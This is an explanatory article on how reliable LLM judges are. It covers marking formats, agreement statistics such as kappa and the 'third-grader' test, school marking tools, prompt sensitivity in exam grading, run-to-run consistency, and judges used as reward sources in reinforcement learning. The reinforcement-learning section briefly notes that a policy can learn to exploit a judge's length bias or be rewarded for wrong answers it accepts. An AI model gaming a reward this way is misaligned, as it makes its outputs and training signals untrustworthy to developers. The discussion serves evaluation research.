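# The reliability of LLM judges on structured tasks, in education and in reinforcement learning

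## How a language model is used as a grader and as a source of reward

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that assesses a piece of work against a stated standard. The work may be a pupil's essay, a solution to a maths problem or the output of another language model. The judge receives the work with instructions and returns a verdict, which can be a mark, a label or a pass or fail. Schools use these verdicts to cut marking time. AI developers use them to compare models and, increasingly, to train models, since training requires verdicts on far more answers than people could read.

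In an early systematic study of LLM judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could stand in for the people who compare chatbot replies. GPT-4 matched human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as the humans matched each other. But the study covered open-ended conversation, where the standard is what people prefer. Agreement with those preferences is weak evidence that a judge can apply a mark scheme correctly, such as when it must decide whether an answer earns two marks out of three.

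### One judging call, step by step

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write a judging call as

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the work being judged, C is the context around it (mostly the prompt, with its instructions and any rubric), ⊕ joins the two into one input, and E is the resulting evaluation. P_LLM is the model, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The judge is the model together with its prompt, so changing the prompt changes the judge even if the model stays the same. Because the tokens are sampled, the same call can also give different verdicts on different runs.

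*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses a language model as a judge in a fairly typical way. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, receives the exam task, the reference solution and the candidate's solution, always in that order, and nothing indicates who or what wrote the candidate's text. It then scores the candidate's solution on ten dimensions of a rubric (a list of criteria, often weighted). These dimensions include whether the result is right, whether the answer covers the legal issues and how well it applies each rule to the facts. Seven of the ten dimensions carry 90 of the 100 raw points.

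The judge replies in text, and code has to extract a verdict from it. Usually the prompt prescribes a layout. For instance, one template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge write a step-by-step analysis followed by a line with the word "Score" and a whole number from 1 to 10. A few lines of ordinary code then find that line and copy the number. This step breaks more easily than one might expect. As Gu and colleagues point out, "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" express the same choice, but a rule written for one wording can miss the other. If the code records a missing verdict as a zero, a pupil loses marks that the judge had awarded.

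Developers can enforce the output format with constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that would violate it, though Gu and colleagues warn that this can distort the model's probabilities and lower the quality of the output. Developers can also calculate the score from the model's probabilities instead of reading it from the text. In its robotics experiment, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a 20-point scale and averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If a judge assigns 60% to a score of 2 and 40% to a score of 3, this method gives 2.4, while the written score would most often be 2.

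### Four formats on one exam question

A three-mark question reads, "A train covers 150 km in 2 hours and then 90 km in 1 hour. Find its average speed for the whole journey, showing your working." The mark scheme gives one mark for the total distance (240 km), one for the total time (3 hours) and one for the final answer (80 km/h). Mira writes 150 + 90 = 240, then 2 + 1 = 3, then 240 ÷ 3 = 70 km/h. Tom writes only "80 km/h".

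| Format | What the judge receives | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on a scale | Question, mark scheme, one answer | Mira 2 out of 3; Tom 1 out of 3 |
| Choice between two answers | Question, mark scheme, both answers | Mira's is better |
| Checklist of criteria | Question, three yes/no criteria, one answer | Mira: met, met, not met; Tom: not met, not met, met |
| Match to a reference answer | Final answer and the key, 80 km/h | Mira wrong; Tom right |

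The last row reverses the order of the two pupils even though no judge has made a mistake. Whoever picks the format therefore decides part of what counts as good work. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark of programs that check answers, similarly criticizes training pipelines that evaluate only the final boxed answer, because they can overlook the quality of the reasoning that led to it.

Comparing every pair in a class of 30 scripts takes 435 judgements, while marking each script once takes 30. But Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes, which seems right, since a comparison doesn't require a fixed meaning for "two marks". Marking one solution at a time against a rubric and a reference answer also makes the result depend heavily on missing steps and partial credit, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes for mathematics marking.

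Giving the judge a reference answer can make its grading much more accurate. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers to each of ten maths questions, in both orders, and counted how often it judged a wrong answer correct. This happened in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt, 6 with an instruction to reason step by step, and 3 with a reference solution. Twenty trials on a 2023 model are weak evidence for any particular rate. When given the problem alone, GPT-4 could solve at least one of those it had misjudged. The wrong answers in the prompt had misled it, so a model may misgrade answers to a question it can solve.

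### Structured tasks, and where the right verdict comes from

A structured task is a judging task with a fixed set of possible verdicts and a stated standard for choosing among them. The train question qualifies in all four formats. A numerical scale alone does not make a task structured. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet score one-sentence interpretations of what mathematics teachers meant in interviews. Its scores followed the broad trend of human ratings across five models but differed substantially in size, and they matched poorly on non-literal remarks. Some of that gap may exist because the judge and the human raters worked from differently worded criteria. But there is also no answer key for what a teacher meant.

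Within structured tasks, the "right" verdict can still rest on quite different things, and the way to check a judge changes accordingly.

The train question has an answer key, so the judge's grades can be checked against it. It is useful to count false acceptances, where the judge passes wrong work, separately from false rejections, where it fails correct work, because a single accuracy figure combines the two.

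The right mark for an essay is the one qualified people would give, but qualified people differ. In its *Official Information Act Request* (2025) on machine marking, New Zealand's exam authority, NZQA, reported that humans agreed 87% of the time in check marking of end-of-year exams and 75% of the time in external moderation of work that schools had marked themselves. If a judge agrees with a human marker 80% of the time, that rate could look weak or strong depending on which figure it is compared with. At least two people must therefore mark the same scripts to establish a human baseline before anyone can interpret the judge's agreement rate.

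Difficulty is different again. Whether a question is hard for 15-year-olds is a fact about 15-year-olds. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, builds on the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

with θ for the person's ability and β for the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance; someone one unit above it has a chance of about 73%. Test developers estimate β from the responses of many test-takers. If only three in ten pupils solve the train problem, then it is hard for that group, however easy it looks to a teacher or a model. To check a difficulty label one needs response data from the right population, and a panel of experts who agree with the label cannot replace it.

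### Judges in schools

In most documented school uses, a teacher reviews the machine's output before it reaches the pupil. Singapore's education ministry has opened its marking tool, Markly, to geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges, and some secondary schools are piloting it for English, history and social studies. The tool comments on content and flags language errors, and teachers edit or reject its suggestions before pupils receive them. In *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, Tushara (2026) reports that one English teacher, Ghazali Abdul Wahab, first marked three to five scripts in detail and fed them into the system so that its feedback would resemble his own. His class went through six drafts in about three weeks, which he estimates would otherwise have taken most of a term. Markly can also give grades, but Ghazali leaves that feature off and grades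 the finished work himself.

No More Marking, an assessment company, has gone further towards letting a model decide. It uses comparative judgement, in which a judge picks the better of two pieces of pupils' writing and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. Its directors, Christodoulou and Wheadon, write in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026) that by April 2026 the company had used AI judges alongside human ones for a year. In the United States, the company Legend.org is developing tools for a consortium of 400 schools. Under the plan its co-founder described in The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026), the AI first assesses work against the teacher's rubric, and the teacher then chooses the final grade.

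LLM judges also label material that doesn't count towards any pupil's mark. Question writers can have a model sort items into easy, medium and hard before anyone answers them. *LLM-As-A-Judge* (Burleigh, 2025) describes a researcher who used LLM judges to rate conversations between simulated students and LiveHint AI, Carnegie Learning's maths assistant. The ratings were meant to give a quick signal of quality while the product was still being developed.

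New Zealand's national writing assessment is the largest scheme here, but it does not use an LLM judge. NZQA put over 55,000 scripts through automated scoring in May 2025, and experienced markers re-checked those near the pass boundary, more than a third of the total. An outside vendor supplied the scoring that time. The authority's in-house replacement, which went live in May 2026, uses DeBERTa-v3-large, according to ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026). Engineers train this fairly small language model on scripts that humans have already marked, and LLMs appear only in supporting roles such as safety screening. Such a scorer has no prompt to reword and has learned its scale from thousands of examples. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) reports that it matched human markers exactly on 79.6% of rubric scores in a sample weighted towards difficult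 cases. This is good evidence about that scorer, but it is no reason to trust a chatbot with a mark scheme pasted into its prompt.

### Judges in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an answer, and some procedure gives that answer a numerical score, called the reward. The model's parameters are then updated to make behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version for language models, does this by comparing answers to the same question.

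Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to the train problem. Because it samples its words at random, the answers differ. A verifier, meaning any program or model that decides whether an answer is correct, gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The training code then computes an advantage for each answer,

A = (r − m) / s

where m is the average reward in the group and s its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 pass, m is 0.25 and s about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the token sequences with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. If all 16 pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to this part of the update. Many set-ups add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, which appears in the objective in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative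 Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025).

This calculation depends only on the verifier's reward, not on whether the answer is correct. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces it as strongly as a correct one.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes the simplest arrangement. Code splits each response into a reasoning trace and a final answer, compares the final answer with the reference, and gives a reward of 1 if they are equivalent and 0 otherwise. The update still strengthens the whole response, including the unchecked reasoning. According to *VerifyBench*, most existing systems judge equivalence with hand-written matching rules, and a crude rule will reject "80 kilometres per hour" if the reference is "80 km/h". Language models are usually brought in to avoid such errors. *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a model built both to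 grade benchmark answers and to supply rewards during training.

Many tasks that developers want a model to do have no answer key. For these tasks, a judge can score each answer against a rubric, and the scores become the rewards. *CDRRM* (2026) argues for explicit rubrics on the grounds that a judge that forms a general impression is unstable and open to biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

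Judges can also refine an existing reward. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with groups of 16 answers. It added the verifier's preference, standardised within each group and given a weight of 0.1, to a reward for correctness and format. Each training batch held 64 groups, so the verifier had to score 1,024 answers before each update. Ghazali can read what Markly wrote about each of his pupils, but no one reads 1,024 verdicts per step, so a judge used this way has to be right without supervision.

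### Reliability, validity and bias

A judge is reliable if the same work gets the same result again, and valid if the result measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge can easily be reliable without being valid. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. In Christodoulou and Wheadon's classroom example, different markers would agree almost perfectly on a ten-word spelling test, but the test covers only a small part of what it takes to write well. An AI judge that measured only essay length would be even more reproducible.

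They also report that their AI judges agree with one another more than human judges do. This supports reliability but is weak evidence of validity, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Their comparison with people is more relevant, since AI and human judges pick the same essay about 82–83% of the time, against about 85% for two humans. These figures come from the company that sells the service, and they don't show what the remaining disagreements have in common.

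Bias means error that leans in one direction, and it is easiest to see by splitting a mark into parts:

mark = true quality + systematic error + random error

Among pieces of work of equal quality, a judge's random error is unrelated to any feature of the work, while its systematic error depends on some feature, such as length, format or wording. Averaging repeated runs reduces random error. If the random error has a spread of one mark and the runs are independent, the average of four runs has a spread of half a mark. But a judge that adds half a mark to every long answer will do so on all four runs, so the average will also be half a mark too high. Checking whether repeated runs give the same mark will therefore never reveal this kind of error.

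The harm a judge's bias does depends on how the scores are used. A judge that gives every pupil one mark too many keeps the class in the right order but passes some pupils who should have failed. In group-based training, the same extra mark cancels out when the code subtracts the group average, as long as no answer was already at the top of the scale. If the judge gives the extra mark only to long answers, subtracting the average does not remove the bias, and the policy can learn to write long answers.

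## Agreement with human graders, and what it leaves out

The usual way to check a judge that gives marks is to run it on scripts that people have already marked and compare the two sets of marks. There are several ways to summarise the comparison, and the choice can change which of two judges looks better.

### Five agreement statistics

Exact agreement is the share of scripts on which the judge and the human give the same mark. Agreement within one point also counts the scripts on which they differ by one. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the two marks. Correlation (usually Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1) measures how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line, so it doesn't change if the judge is two marks too harsh on everybody.

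Quadratic weighted kappa takes a little more explaining. It measures agreement on an ordered scale, corrects for chance, and penalises each disagreement by its square, so that a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one:

κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), where w_ij = (i − j)²

O_ij is the share of scripts that the human marks i and the judge marks j. E_ij is the share expected if the judge's marks were randomly shuffled among the scripts, which equals the share of scripts the human marks i multiplied by the share the judge marks j. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than this shuffling would produce.

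Suppose human markers give 100 essays 5 twos, 30 threes, 40 fours and 25 fives. A judge that ignores the essays and always answers 4 is within one point on 95 of them. Its squared disagreements add up to 5 × 4 + 30 × 1 + 25 × 1 = 75, or 0.75 per essay. Shuffling its marks changes nothing, since they are all fours, so the expected disagreement is also 0.75 and kappa is 1 − 0.75/0.75 = 0. Compare it with a second judge that reads every essay perfectly but gives each one a mark too few:

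| | Always answers 4 | Always one mark too low |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 40% | 0% |
| Within one point | 95% | 100% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Correlation | undefined | 1.00 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

The judge that has read nothing scores better on exact agreement and mean absolute error than the harsh judge, whose marks are all exactly one too low. Correlation and kappa distinguish the two judges, but correlation does not show that the harsh judge marks too low.

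Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on how varied the scripts are. If a judge and a human have the same average mark and the same spread as in this example, and their squared disagreement averages 0.5, kappa is 0.66. If the marks are spread twice as widely, the same disagreement gives a kappa of 0.91. A kappa from a mixed national sample therefore can't be compared directly with one from a single selective school.

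### "Within one point" on a two-point scale

In November 2026 CoGrader, which sells an essay grader to teachers, announced that its grader for the Texas state tests (STAAR) came within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers. The rate was 99.7% for short answers and 96.0% for essays. The announcement, in EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), gives neither the scales nor the distribution of marks.

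These agreement rates depend heavily on the scoring scales. CoGrader's *AI STAAR SCR Grader* page gives a 0 to 2 scale for short answers. A grader that gave every answer a 1 would always be within one point, slightly better than the 99.7% in the announcement. Texas also has short writing questions worth a single point, on which no grader can miss by more than one. The three percentages together imply that roughly three in five of the tested answers were short, so most of the headline figure comes from questions on which a grader could hardly miss by more than one point.

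The essay figure of 96.0% is stronger evidence of skill, because a constant answer would come within one point on only half the essays in a set with equal numbers at each mark from 0 to 5. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Grade 6 Reading Language Arts Constructed-Response Scoring Guide* (2026), a rater scores each essay on a five-point rubric, and the guide prints examples at every score point. CoGrader took its test answers from guides like this one and from rater-training materials. Examples that an agency picks to illustrate a rubric may be clearer than ordinary scripts. CoGrader's product also uses the released guides as calibration material, so the result could overstate its accuracy on new questions unless the company kept the test answers separate from that material.

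More usefully, the announcement also reports that the grader matched the official score exactly on 80.4% of answers, compared with 63–75% for two trained raters. This comparison is fair only if both figures come from the same mix of questions, because human agreement also depends on the scoring scale. In the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), two human raters agreed exactly on 90–97% of answers to the one-point questions, 68–84% on the two-point questions, and 60–69% when marking the ideas in an essay from 0 to 3. The choice of scripts also affects the measured agreement. The agency found that the scripts available for retraining its scoring engine were mostly ones on which the raters had agreed, which made human agreement look higher than it was.

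Two measures of agreement can differ widely on the same papers, as a second product shows. Teaching Lab Studio reports that its grader EnlightenAI came within one point of the human score on 98.17% of 437 papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33. Without weights, Cohen's kappa counts a one-point miss the same as a larger one, so a grader with a kappa of 0.33 can still be useful, but its exact matches were not far above what chance would produce.

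### Two exams that people marked twice

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) uses two exams from KAUST, a science university in Saudi Arabia. Every script had two human marks, which provided a human baseline. In the first exam, a computer vision practical, 570 students wrote code for three questions worth 35 marks in total. Ten fixed pairs of graders marked about 57 students each, and the two graders in a pair worked independently. The second exam, from a machine-learning course, had 1,038 students, 49 graders and about 65 marks.

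The judges received the question, the student's code, the rubric, a reference solution and, where they existed, marking guidelines. They never ran the code or saw its output. The study tested 171 combinations of model and prompt on the first exam and 162 on the second.

On the first exam, the two human graders differed by 2.61 marks on average. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two humans by 1.64 marks, with almost no overall tendency to mark higher or lower than they did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 differed by 2.43 marks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 3.54. The 17 open models, whose weights anyone can download, ranged from 2.85 to 7.49.

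Comparing 1.64 with 2.61 makes the judge look better relative to humans than it is, because averaging two graders' marks cancels part of their error. Suppose each human's mark is the true quality plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. The difference between two humans' marks then has a standard deviation of √2 σ, or about 1.41σ. The difference between an equally good third human's mark and the average of the first two has a standard deviation of √1.5 σ, or about 1.22σ, which is 13% less. On this exam, the third human's figure would be about 2.26, so GPT-5.5 is not better than a human, even though its figure of 2.43 is lower than the 2.61 between two humans.

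Habibullah and colleagues correct for this with what they call a third-grader test. For each student it takes the judge's average distance from the two human marks and subtracts the distance between the humans:

d = ½(|J − G₁| + |J − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|

J is the judge's mark, and G₁ and G₂ are the humans' marks. If the humans give 20 and 26 and the judge gives 29, the judge's distances from them are 9 and 3, which average 6. The humans are also 6 apart, so d is 0. If the judge were another human from the same pool, d would average zero over many students, because the three graders would be interchangeable. A negative average means the judge differs from the humans less than they differ from each other.

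Gemini 3 Flash still passed comfortably, with an average d of −0.54 (95% confidence interval −0.71 to −0.36). GPT-5.5 scored +0.19, but its interval included zero, so the test could not distinguish it from a human grader. Claude Opus 5, at +1.13, was clearly worse than a human grader. This is strong evidence that some judges can match people on a real exam with partial credit. According to the study, however, a better score means that a judge is more reliable, not that it is more correct, because the test's only information about the scripts is the two human marks.

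### The "strict grader" prompt

All of these results came from a neutral prompt that called the judge a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. Habibullah and colleagues then replaced this description with three sentences that an instructor might write. These told the judge that it was a harsh teaching assistant, and that it should award the lowest defensible score to incomplete or buggy work and "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly".

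On the first exam, this pushed 14 of the 17 open models out of the usable range. The study defines that range as an error below 8 marks out of 35, about three times the human difference. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave every student zero. The stronger closed models graded more harshly but stayed in range.

| | First exam, neutral → strict | Second exam, neutral → strict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 → 2.75 | 3.40 → 3.67 |
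| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 → 4.43 | 3.54 → 3.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.14 → 9.82 | 10.64 → 5.42 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 → 20.29 | 4.57 → 13.24 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 → 26.03 | 8.96 → 17.32 |
| Difference between two humans | 2.61 | 5.13 |

(Mean absolute error in marks, out of 35 on the first exam and about 65 on the second.)

The tone of the prompt had little effect on the marks. With the two sentences about withholding credit kept and "harsh" changed to "fair", Mistral-Small-24B still gave almost nobody any marks. Adding "harsh" to the neutral prompt without those sentences changed the scores from the five models tested by less than a mark. The sentence about partial credit alone made two of three models stop grading. That sentence conflicts with a rubric that requires partial credit, and it depends on whether the code runs, which the judges could not observe.

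The models failed in different ways, which a single error figure hides. Some gave whole submissions zero, some marked everyone down, and others gave zero on one question while grading the rest. In one case, both humans gave a student 12 out of 12 on the first question and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B recorded 0, although its written explanation listed partial credit adding up to 10. The cause is unknown. The score may have followed the harsh sentence in the prompt while the explanation followed the rubric. If that conflict were the cause, removing the itemised breakdown from the prompt should have helped, but on the first exam it made all five tested models worse.

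On the second exam, the same strict prompt made 10 of the 17 open models less accurate and improved the other seven. Four of the 10 ended up outside the usable range, which was scaled up for this exam. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 models had been too generous on this exam, so the added harshness offset an existing error. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had overmarked by about 10 marks. The strict prompt halved its error on this exam but tripled it on the first. An instructor who tested the prompt with this model on only the second exam would conclude that strictness makes a judge more accurate.

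Habibullah and colleagues also tried to undo the strict prompt's damage through prompting alone. Asking for one rubric item at a time worked for only one of four models. Having each model mark under both the strict and neutral prompts and then reconcile the differences brought all four back to roughly their neutral results, but it cost three times as much as using the neutral prompt alone.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The study trained five open models, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters, each on about 3,900 marked answers from the two exams. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. It then tested the models on students whose work was not in the training data. Average error fell from 5.54 to 1.87 on the first exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the second. In the third-grader test, the tuned models beat a human grader in nine of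 the ten combinations of model and exam and matched one in the tenth. The strict prompt had added almost 20 marks of error to one of the untuned models, but it added at most 0.32 to the tuned models.

However, these were new students answering questions the model had seen in training. When the study trained a model on one exam and tested it on the other, average error still fell, from 5.54 to 3.57 marks on the first exam and from 7.95 to 5.36 on the second. The two human graders differed by only 2.83 and 5.19 marks, respectively, on the same students. Most of the model's skill carried over to an exam with no marked examples of its own, but not enough to reach human level.

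### Mathematics, handwriting and command lines

Results from other exams vary widely. Some of the weakest are in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026), in which six models marked 28 students' answers to seven discrete mathematics questions. Sapkota and Murshed used a strict prompt, then a more liberal one with instructions to credit valid ideas despite imperfect notation. The liberal prompt reduced the average error per question for all six models. Even so, the best exact agreement on individual questions was 22%, and the lowest average error on the exam total was 8 marks, when the human totals spanned only about 30.

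The liberal prompt reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's error on the total from 12.66 to 8.00, but the correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With 28 students, neither correlation is precise, but these results don't suggest that the judge got better at telling strong students from weak ones. Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal prompt after early results had looked too harsh, so part of the reduction in error comes from fitting the prompt to this exam. Without a second human marker for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the remaining disagreement with the human marks is due to errors by the LLM judges.

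*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 with human marks on a handwritten computer graphics exam in Arabic and English. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, marked the papers using Claude Opus 4.6. Its average error on the 20 papers compared was 0.85 marks out of 20. It gave 0.68 marks too many on average, so most of its error was in one direction, which a correlation can't show. It did worst on hand-drawn answers. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, did all the human marking, so this study has no human baseline either.

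The figures of 0.97 and 0.58 can't be used to rank the models, because the graphics exam included multiple-choice items, the mathematics exam was entirely open-ended, and the samples were tiny. Results vary widely in the earlier work that AlGhamdi reviews. Emirtekin's (2025) survey of 49 studies found quadratic weighted kappas from 0.45 to 0.99. On engineering quizzes with hand-drawn circuits, Perš and colleagues (2026) found a typical difference of about 8 points out of 100. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) had GPT-5 mark the open-ended part of a calculus exam at ETH Zürich for 342 students. Its marks accounted for 85% of the variation in the human marks. Filtering out doubtful items raised this to 95%, but left about 70% of the items for people to mark.

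The type of question explains some of this. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon et al., 2026) compared four models with three instructors on 1,200 short answers in which students wrote Linux commands. The best model reached an intraclass correlation of 0.888, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than disagreement between graders. Agreement fell steadily from commands that only display information to those that manage a running system. Giving the judge a detailed rubric mattered more than which company's model was used.

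### Does human-level agreement justify replacing a human?

Gil Flores, CoGrader's founder, calls it a fair test of an automated scorer to ask whether it matches a trained rater about as often as another trained rater does. The reasoning is attractive, since a school that accepts either of two markers seems to have no grounds for refusing a third who is just as close to both. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

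1. The marks of qualified people are the right standard for the work.
2. The judge differs from those people no more than they differ from each other.
3. The average size of the difference is what matters in a marker.
4. Agreement measured on one set of scripts will hold wherever the school uses the judge.

The KAUST results strongly support the claim about agreement for the best judges on those two exams, but the other three premises are weaker.

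Human marks are a reasonable standard where nothing better exists, as with partial credit for a half-finished proof. But they are noisy, partly because of errors. On KAUST's second exam, nine students had a zero from one grader and real marks from the other, apparently because the system had stored missing marks as zeros. On the first exam, the average difference between paired graders ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 marks, depending on the pair, and the largest disagreement over a single script was 24.1 marks out of 35. A judge that grades such a script correctly will disagree with whichever human got it wrong. If both humans make the same mistake, a judge that also makes it will look excellent. When the answer is code, running it would settle some of these cases without relying on anyone's opinion.

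The average error is a poor guide to what happens to individual students. In a study described in AlGhamdi's review, Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024) tried GPT-4 on a thermodynamics exam. About 95% of the students it passed deserved to pass, but it passed only about half of the students who deserved to. For a student near the pass mark, whether that decision is right matters much more than the average error. Errors on individual questions can also partly cancel in the total. On KAUST's first exam, the cheaper Gemini Flash-Lite undermarked one question by 2.12 marks and overmarked another by 0.63.

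A harsh human grader at KAUST affected the 57 or so students in one batch, whereas an LLM judge that misreads a line of the rubric can make the same mistake on all 570. But if the judge is equally harsh towards everyone, that is easy to correct once someone has measured it, while a harsh human grader disadvantages only the students who happen to be in their batch. A single judge may well be fairer than twenty people if its errors are uniform, but it may be less fair, even with a smaller average error, if they depend on how a student writes or lays out an answer.

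The assumption that agreement will carry over to other prompts and exams is the weakest of the four. Mistral-Small-24B had an error of 3.66 with one prompt, but gave every student zero when three sentences were added. Across the 17 open models, accuracy on the first exam had almost no relation to accuracy on the second (a rank correlation of −0.07). Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the worst of them on one exam and statistically tied for best on the other. The leading closed models were far more consistent, and with the neutral prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error stayed below the difference between human graders on both exams. But this is one good result from one university, so a school would still need to check the judge on its own exam with the prompt it intends to use.

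That check requires scripts with human marks, so it takes up some of the time the judge is meant to save. A school that replaces one of two markers needs no extra marking for the check, because every script still has a human mark to compare with the judge's. If it replaces both, it has to double-mark a fresh sample for each new exam, or it won't find out when the judge has gone wrong.

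## Consistency: whether the same work gets the same mark

If a school marks Tom's answer to the train question twice, he should get the same mark both times, even if he leaves a blank line above his answer in one copy. A judge is repeatable if an identical input gets the same verdict on every run. It is invariant to a change if the change does not affect the verdict. The change could be a new layout, a paraphrase, extra length or a different order of presentation. A judge can have one property without the other. For example, it might give Tom one mark every time for "80 km/h" and zero every time for the same answer indented by two spaces.

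A judge can be repeatable and invariant without being accurate. For example, a judge that gives every essay a 4 is perfectly repeatable, and its mark stays the same even after changes that should lower it. A consistency check therefore needs a second test, which makes the work worse and checks that the mark falls.

### Running the same judge again

Some of the best results on repeatability come from a Belgian engineering entrance exam. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash mark 435 handwritten geometry papers four times. The judge graded each question in a separate call, using an image of the answer and a list of criteria, and returned true or false for each criterion. Code then added up the marks. Two runs differed by 0.58 marks out of 40 on average, and the intraclass correlation was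 0.99.

An individual candidate's result could still depend on the run. Only 49% of papers got the same total on all four runs, and 23 papers (5.3%) passed on some runs and failed on others. Those 23 averaged 19.88 marks against a pass mark of 20. The four runs agreed on 97% of the yes/no decisions. Agreement was lowest (88% and 92% of papers) on two criteria that required the judge to decide whether a written proof was sufficient.

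Choosing between two similar answers is much less repeatable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare a pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The study measures instability with a flip rate:

flip rate = 1 − (runs that gave the most common verdict) / (all runs)

The flip rate averaged 13.6% but varied widely between tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 tasks exceeded 20% for each judge. The highest was 56%, and a rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Two runs disagree more often than the flip rate suggests. If 80% of runs pick one answer and 20% pick the other, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs will pick different answers 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time.

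These rates don't apply to ordinary marking. Yagubyan chose closely matched pairs as a stress test, and when the judges scored the answers separately, both sets averaged above 9 out of 10. The study also randomised which answer came first, so the order of the answers, rather than chance, caused some of the flips.

The easiest way to make a judge more consistent is to lower its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token. Setting it to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how the provider's servers process requests, though order effects could explain some of them. Lowering the temperature seems to have little effect on how strictly a judge marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay marking, lowering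 it changed the average mark by at most 9 points out of 1,000 for each of 11 judges.

Developers can also run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Using three runs raised this to about 90%, and using eleven raised it to 95%, but the less stable tasks needed 15 runs to reach 90%. Yagubyan counts verdicts that differ from the majority as incorrect, which assumes the majority is right.

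Repeated runs improve accuracy only slightly. On the Belgian exam, single runs differed from the human marks by 1.88 to 2.01 marks on average, and the average of all four runs differed by 1.87. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that taking five votes instead of one raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 46.3% to 48.2%. The votes were strongly correlated, so a model that got a comparison wrong once usually got it wrong again. It therefore makes sense to save repeated runs for scripts near a grade boundary, where a small change in the mark can change the result. Even there, if the runs disagree, it is probably better to ask a person.

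### Order and length

A judge comparing two answers can change its verdict when their order is swapped. Yang and colleagues tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to be difficult for judges. Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32.0% of the comparisons. The much stronger MiniMax models changed theirs on 11.7% to 14.7%, and the newest, MiniMax-M2.7, was at the top of that range. The study ran these judges at a temperature of 0.1, so chance should account for little of the inconsistency.

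Swapping the order of the answers reveals a judge's bias towards one position because, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, a biased judge then gives contradictory verdicts. Repeating the comparison in the same order leaves the bias hidden, as it would any systematic error.

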